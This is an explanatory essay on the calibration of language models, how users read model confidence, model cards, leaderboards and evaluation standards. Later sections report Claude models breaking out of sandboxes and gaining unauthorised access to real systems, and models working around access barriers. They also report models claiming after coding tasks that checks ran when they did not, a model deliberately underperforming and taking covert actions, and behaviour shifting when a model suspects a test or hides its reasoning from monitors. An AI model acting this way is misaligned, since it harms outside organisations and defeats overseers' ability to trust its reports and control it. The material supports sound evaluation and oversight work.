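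A calibrator trained on seven datasets together had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that Zhang and colleagues had held out from its training. That was lower than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. But the first calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

### Does alignment trade off against calibration?

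Hu and colleagues describe an "alignment-calibration trade-off", in which making a model more helpful and safe systematically degrades its calibration. They leave open whether current alignment methods are fundamentally incompatible with calibration.

Experiments that follow one model through training suggest that common post-training methods often damage calibration unless something in the training protects it. This happened to GPT-4, LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports an exception in models that take both images and text. After fine-tuning, their accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened.

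A true trade-off would mean that developers can't restore calibration without giving up some of the gains from post-training. Xiao and colleagues argue that this trade-off exists for accuracy above a threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error.

This may describe what fine-tuning can do to a network's own probabilities, but it doesn't apply when a developer adjusts the confidence separately, for example by temperature scaling, without changing any answers. The adjustment has to suit the questions users ask, however, and it can fail badly when those questions change, as the agents' calibrators show.

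The repairs also seem to preserve what people liked about the post-trained models. When GPT-4 compared answers from before and after the repair by Xiao and colleagues, the repaired model won 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. But these comparisons used general requests and didn't test whether a repaired model still refuses dangerous requests or protects private data. The evidence that recalibration by fine-tuning is compatible with alignment is therefore much stronger for helpfulness than for safety.

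## Whether people read a model's confidence correctly

Developers can measure and correct a model's internal confidence, but most users never see it. They have to judge how likely an answer is to be right from its wording. If a model writes every answer in the same assured tone, it can mislead them even if its probabilities are well calibrated.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between models' confidence in their answers and people's confidence in those answers. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. Participants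 didn't see the models' confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues showed some participants the models' ordinary explanations and others explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", whatever the model's actual confidence. They then estimated the effect of honest wording using only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

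| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE | Readers, ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC | Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC | Readers, ordinary wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC | Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

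Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They were also far too confident in the models on the multiple-choice questions. The difference in calibration was small for GPT-4o mini.

Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's own probabilities separated them much better on the same questions.

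Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Matched wording improved calibration and discrimination for all three models. The table probably overstates the improvement, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for readers of GPT-3.5's explanations was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary wording.

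Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also gave their own answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

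### Plain answers and confident mistakes

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and let them either rely on a model's answer or look it up. Participants saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They relied on confident openings about 90% of the time and chose to look up the answer after about 90% of hedged ones. They also relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about 90% of the time, so a model that never mentions uncertainty sounds certain to readers.

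Three more groups of 25 players each played 50 rounds of a game with full answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong. In one group, right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, and players made the right choice 97% of the time.

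In the first 20 rounds, the other two groups saw five misleading answers, which were confident mistakes for one group and correct but hedged answers for the other. In the last 30 rounds, the wording was perfectly reliable for both groups. The players who had seen needless hedging then made the right choice 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen confident mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues call the second group's early behaviour overreliance, because players accepted 81% of confident answers when only 66% were right. But under the scoring rule, a player who knew nothing about the capitals should have accepted every confident answer, because each would have earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, compared with zero for looking up the capital.

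The later losses are better evidence of harm. Players in this group accepted only 9% of hedged answers, so they probably made most of their later mistakes by rejecting confident answers that were right. A few confident mistakes had apparently led them to distrust the model's confidence even though it was now reliable. The groups were small, though, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out careless ones.

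### Experiments with labels, percentages and highlighting

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer. Participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the chatbot showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, a tiny difference given how far apart the signals were.

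The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Trust fell most after confident mistakes. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference.

High confidence appeared on both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows how persuasive the signals were but not whether accurate ones would improve decisions. The effect may have been small partly because people disagree about what the signals mean. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, a belief that would give users little reason to check it themselves.

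Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how uncertainty scores affect people's decisions. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on individual words.

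| Display | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One score | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words increased agreement with the model by almost the same amount for right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) as for wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the gains and losses cancelled out. Showing a score for each step was meant to encourage caution, but it reduced the share of questions that people checked with a web search from 34.2% to 24.7%.

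Villavicencio and colleagues estimated and drew the uncertainty differently in each condition, so they can't attribute the differences to the level of detail alone. They also suggest that overconfident scores may have limited the benefit. Wording can matter too. In a 2024 study they cite by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

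The benefit of showing uncertainty seems to depend on how good the signal is and what the reader can do about it. In the capitals game, the signal was perfect for one group and looking up an answer took no effort. Neither was true of the medical questions. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right.

### How far the experiments carry over

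These experiments assign people to displays at random, so they can show that a display changes trust, checking or decisions, but not how large the effect would be in ordinary use. The tasks lasted minutes, and the participants were recruits who answered questions that weren't their own and couldn't ask the model to explain its answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so relying on them may be more reasonable, but users may also get out of the habit of checking.

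Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that these records show the mixture of cues people meet in practice. But they mostly show what a user typed next, and leave out what the user believed or did afterward. For example, a patient who stops replying may have accepted the advice or called a doctor.

### When a model is uncertain about the same things as people

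A confidence signal might be easier to understand if models were uncertain about the same questions as people. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the uncertainty of ten small open models with that of survey respondents on 2,998 opinion questions. They used the entropy of the respondents' answers to measure human uncertainty, and measures based on token probabilities for the models.

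Several measures, including the entropy over the answer options, had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human uncertainty in every model. Yet the models chose the most popular human answer only 27% to 43% of the time, when chance would give about 27%, and their rankings of the options were almost unrelated to people's. Entropy can still correlate with human uncertainty because it doesn't depend on which option gets the probability, so a model that puts 80% on "agree" has the same entropy as a public in which 80% disagree.

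Matching people's uncertainty also differs from being calibrated, because many people can share the same mistake. If most respondents think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that copies their uncertainty will be confident in the wrong answer. If people are divided over an obscure fact that the model knows, a calibrated model should be more certain than they are. And disagreement within a group doesn't mean its members are unsure, since half the public can be sure of one view and half of the opposite.

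Moore and colleagues therefore tested calibration separately, on MMLU, and found moderate to strong evidence of it for the measures that tracked human uncertainty. One exception appeared when they checked how the distance between a model's answer probabilities and the correct answer changed as the model became less certain. When they measured uncertainty as entropy over the whole vocabulary, this distance changed in the opposite direction for one Mistral model from the other nine models, although the measure tracked human uncertainty in all ten. They didn't test whether users find human-like uncertainty easier to interpret.

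### Eight ratings and one impression

Researchers can also ask people directly how much they trust a model. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, turned TrustLLM's eight dimensions into a questionnaire called PT-LLM-8. They replaced machine ethics with legal compliance because they thought users couldn't reliably judge a model's ethics. Each item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and one continues "provide unbiased and fair responses". The 752 participants, all in the United Kingdom, rated their most-used language model from 0 to 10.

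People who rated one item highly tended to rate the rest highly too, so the ratings behaved largely as a single factor. In the half of the sample used to explore the scale's structure, one factor accounted for 64% of the variance. The scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1.

Users may form a general impression of a model and apply it to qualities they can't observe. Someone who finds a chatbot's facts reliable may assume that it also keeps personal data safe. But the questionnaire's format may have strengthened this pattern, since each dimension had only one item, and every item was positive and began with the same words. The sample also left out people who neither used a model often nor relied on it much. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro et al., 2025) used different questions with about 1,000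 Americans and found two factors, which Yankouskaya and colleagues describe as emotional closeness and reliance.

People rated the dimensions differently despite the single factor. The average rating was 7.9 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for handling personal data securely.

The factor also doesn't show that the eight qualities go together in models, because it describes differences between people, many of whom may have been rating the same chatbot. That question requires tests of the models themselves, which often find that the qualities don't go together. For example, Li and colleagues found that preference training made models better at recognising immoral actions but more prone to agree with stereotypes. A high PT-LLM-8 score is therefore evidence of how much users trust a model, but it can't show whether their trust is justified.

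### Should users see the uncertainty?

The main objection to showing uncertainty is that people prefer confident answers. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this in preference-training data. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the responses that annotators rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. A reward model trained on such data had a much stronger bias against hedges, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

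The human preference is slight, and annotators don't usually bear the consequences of a wrong answer. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. One interviewee said that after a confident mistake they would "probably not use AI again". They were responding to an imagined case, and it would take a long-term study to show whether people really stop using AI.

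Hu and colleagues reply that a system can use its confidence without displaying it. This works well if a web search settles the question. If the search doesn't, the system still has to answer or abstain, and an answer with no stated confidence will sound certain.

A model that abstained whenever its confidence was low would withhold many correct answers, because current signals separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% this way means discarding more than half of its valid answers. If 750 of 1,000 answers were right, the user would lose over 375 right ones. If the model hedges instead, the user still gets those answers, with a warning to check them.

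A system can first act on its internal confidence estimate, then tell the user about any serious doubt that remains. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and keep plain statements for answers they are confident about. They would also set the confidence threshold for plain statements by use, so an entertainment chatbot could sound certain at a lower level of confidence than one for critical work.

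## What developers and public leaderboards report

Most people who choose a language model cannot test its calibration themselves, so they rely on public leaderboards and system cards, the reports that developers release with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

### Model reports since GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, which showed that post-training had made the model's calibration worse. Hu and colleagues looked for anything similar in later reports from ten developers. These reports covered GPT-4V to GPT-5.5, Claude 3 to Claude 4.6, Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, and models from Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, Cohere and Moonshot. Some give accuracy on factual questions, but none includes a calibration metric, which would compare a model's confidence with how often it was right.

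The list stops before GPT-6, Claude Fable and Mythos 5, and Gemini 4. Newer cards from OpenAI and Anthropic contain a fair number of honesty tests, but these mostly count errors, abstentions and false statements.

For the hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither rate uses the model's confidence, so they can't show whether Astra was less sure of the answers it got wrong.

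OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, but the choice of conversations may also bias the comparison in favor of the newer model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. On a test made only of questions that the first model got wrong, the first model will do much worse than the second, although they are equally accurate overall.

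Two other tests in the card check whether the model is honest about its own work. In one, the task needs a web search but the search tool is broken, and the model fails if its final message doesn't mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The other counts misleading statements after coding tasks, such as saying that it ran a check when it didn't. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. A user who reads "all tests passed" will be more confident in the code, so these failures mislead people in much the same way as overconfidence. But the tests don't measure how often the code was right when the model said it was.

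The honesty section of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests of factual hallucination in English and other languages, false premises, and hallucination about the input, along with MASK, a benchmark of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes calibration, meaning that the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. TrustGen similarly called calibration part of honesty but scored honesty without it.

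The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for biological research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This is a judgment about the model's taste in research ideas, and it does not include an error rate at any level of confidence.

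### Three public tests

Humanity's Last Exam prompts models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Its leaderboard shows accuracy alongside root-mean-square calibration error, which weights large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does.

Because the questions are so hard, this score has mostly measured whether a model reported low confidence, and o3 did so far more than o1. A model could score well by giving every answer the same low confidence, much as Model B got an ECE of zero, so readers also need AUROC.

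SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with one correct answer. A grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hu and colleagues report that leading models get around half the questions right. They also report that the original 2024 study, by OpenAI researchers, asked models to state their confidence. Every model tested was overconfident. But developers who report SimpleQA results usually give the accuracy, which rewards guessing, and leave out the stated confidence.

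AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for an abstention. The index is the average score multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

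*Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index and on accuracy, but only 15th on the non-hallucination rate. A model can lead on the first two measures and still hallucinate at a higher rate than its competitors. Suppose Model X answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while Model Y gets 40 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 45. X has the higher index, at 30 (60 minus 30) against 25 (40 minus 15). But X answered wrongly on 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 75%, while Y answered wrongly on 15 of 60, a rate of 25%.

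X answers more questions correctly, while Y is less likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Someone who can check answers easily may prefer X. The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

### When errors cost points

Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table shows their scores out of 100 with different point deductions for each wrong answer.

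| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to justify a guess | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5.25 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is below about 0.04, the value at which the two scores are equal (24 − 75k = 22 − 26k). So GPT-5-thinking-mini is the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

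At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would beat them. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 of every 48 questions it answered, or 46%, just short of breaking even. The comparison is slightly harsh because the table applies the penalty to answers the models had already given, and they might have abstained more if they had been told about the penalty beforehand.

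The choice of score also affects whether a new version of a model looks better than the old one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore higher, but its net score (right answers minus wrong answers) was slightly lower.

Abstention rates give some information about calibration, but they show how a model behaves at only one confidence threshold, which may be the model's own.

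### The claim that Mythos 5.2 is low risk

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. This alignment claim has serious consequences because the company used it to support a release.

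Anthropic had earlier rated this kind of risk as very low, and raised the rating to low in the summer of 2026. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore combines an estimate of how dangerous the model is with the evaluator's doubt about that estimate, and a reader who sees only "low" can't separate the two.

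Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompt told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access. But because of a mistake in the set-up, the model was connected to the open internet, and the systems it broke into were real.

The fullest version of the argument for the low rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its main steps are roughly these:

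- Models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide from evaluators.
- The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere and has escaped notice is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in some contexts could also escape notice, but its expected harm is low.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that remained.

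Four arguments support the third step. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic rates undetected misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, but as "very unlikely" based on all four together.

Combining evidence like this is legitimate, but the result depends on whether the arguments could all fail for the same reason. Suppose two kinds of test would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If both fail because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, both could miss it up to 20% of the time. Anthropic lists this danger among the limitations of its assessment, alongside stronger hidden capabilities, sudden changes with scale, and misalignment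 in contexts it hasn't examined.

One behavioural test behind the Mythos 5.2 rating used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

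The large fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Anthropic reduced this behaviour under these conditions, but concluding that the risk is low needs much more argument. The everyday rate could be far lower than 3.1%, because the scenarios use a sandbox that is easier to leave than a real one. But a model may carry out millions of tasks. If it overstepped in one of every 100,000, ten million tasks would still include about a hundred cases, and the risk would depend on how bad the worst of them was and whether a safeguard stopped it.

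Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but he criticizes how Anthropic reaches its ratings in general, calling the process "ultimately a function of vibes". In his account, the company collects a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and then the company decides whether they have crossed a line. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but he wants to know beforehand what result would lead to a different one. This is a fair request, because tests add little support for a rating if no plausible result would have changed it.

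OpenAI's main claim about Astra, that it is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, is easier to check because it is comparative. OpenAI gives results for both models on the same tests. When a task ran into a barrier such as an access error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated workplaces, with no instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. These figures support OpenAI's claim, but they don't establish how well aligned a model needs to be. OpenAI also warns that even a test with no failures doesn't show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

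### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may act differently when it suspects a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which argues that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

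Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 4% × 20% = 0.8% of them. With 100 independent scenarios, they have about a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model never suspected a test, that result would be practically impossible.

But Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that this makes no difference, and act as it would have anyway. Anthropic trains for that and, in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. We would also need to know how often Mythos 5.2 considers this possibility in ordinary work. If it does so in 96% of real tasks too, its suspicion can't make it behave better only in tests.

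Anthropic has a second measure, based on interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. An investigator uses the tools to examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test internally and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts with such a score:

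| Model | Share of audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted cases in which that awareness seemed to shape a choice. The second behavior is more worrying, even though its percentage is lower.

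As cheema points out, the 43% still doesn't show what the choice would otherwise have been. Anthropic says little about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers know the audit results may be biased but can't correct for the bias.

The bias may not always make the model look better. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that the systems around it were simulated, and a model that believes this has less reason to be cautious. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed.

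To see how Astra behaves in realistic work rather than artificial tests, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. It found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, but it reports in the same card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning instead of better conduct. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so this effect may be small, but the flag counts alone can't rule it out.

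### What outside checks add

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates the capabilities and potential dangers of AI systems. Its summary of pre-release tests on Mythos 5.2 shows how limited an outside check can be (METR, 2026). METR worked unpaid, using Anthropic's API and some information from the company. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

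A later assessment, which METR published on 5 November, drew on much more internal information, and this seems to have made a difference. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had stated that the company's internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period, and that external testing was consistent with this. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's fuller assessment put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. That estimate is too close to 2, and its range too wide, to establish whether the pace had doubled. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold.

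METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in November 2026, and said that the report understated the acceleration. This is the clearest benefit of outside review, since nobody who had only the published report could have made that correction. But readers have to take much of METR's case on trust too, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic thought that publishing it could speed up other developers.

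Preparing for outside review can turn up problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents and found three. It found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The first search had missed this incident because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

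### What developers leave out

A developer's report of a failure is strong evidence, because the company has little reason to invent one. A report of success is weaker evidence, because the developer chooses the tests, the comparison models and the results to publish. If a company runs twenty noisy tests on a new model and an equally good old one, the new model will score higher on about ten by luck. A model card that included only those ten would show an improvement on every test listed.

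The recent cards also include unfavorable results. OpenAI announced prominently that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared. OpenAI also keeps a dated list of changes to the Astra card. It has corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests can't show, and removed a chart it thought confusing.

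These are good habits, but they apply only to tests that a developer chose to run and publish. If a company stops reporting calibration, as OpenAI did after GPT-4, readers can't tell whether it stopped measuring calibration, found that it had worsened, or thought nobody was interested.

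## What standards and guidelines ask of an evaluation

Developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish unless outside rules constrain them. Governments and researchers have written several documents that could limit these choices, but few are binding. Most of the guidance calls for some account of how uncertain a test result is. None of the official documents below requires developers to report whether a model's own confidence is calibrated.

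### Voluntary guidance from the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

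NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Liu and colleagues put calibration under reliability, but NIST's definition covers only whether a system works, not whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. The framework does call for performance tests "with associated measures of uncertainty", but this refers to the evaluator's uncertainty about the result.

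The framework may change. Slides from NIST (2026) list a revision that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

NIST gives more detailed advice in AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program or another model grades. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST advises evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in a score and qualify the claims they make from it.

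Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators ask agents how confident they are and compare the answers with what happens, a step it describes as "absent from the current draft". The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task, and found that most agents couldn't tell the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. They recommend measuring this ability, called discrimination, as well as calibration. They are promoting their own framework, and they call the findings preliminary.

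In their comment, they also warn anyone who follows the advice that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort calibration more than accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time, but the key wrongly rejects a tenth of its right answers. Its measured accuracy falls by about a tenth, to 85.5%, while its ECE rises from zero to 0.095. When the Princeton group removed faulty tasks from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent's self-knowledge scores improved.

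NIST has since turned to other kinds of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's name for AI.) The draft is open for comment until 22 February.

### Advice for outside evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators, in July 2026. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote the guide, which still linked to the draft version of AI 800-2. It recommends reporting "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", checking automated graders against human judgements, and explaining why a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a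 model remarks that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it could affect the results.

The guide mentions calibration only for graders. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This exclusion is a large gap for alignment claims, which are usually about propensities.

The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model do so on one part of the benchmark and report results only on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test, which makes the score less precise. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150. If the model gets 70% of them right, the margin of error is between 7 and 9 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the whole benchmark. The larger margin is still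 preferable to a precise score on questions used to tune the prompts.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

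Article 15 doesn't mention calibration or margins of error. Suppose a provider tests a system on 50 cases, finds 45 right answers and declares an accuracy of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which a buyer would want to know. Article 9 is somewhat stricter about method, since providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and so have to decide in advance what counts as passing. Mowshowitz complained that, for Anthropic's risk ratings, nobody outside the company knew beforehand what would count as passing.

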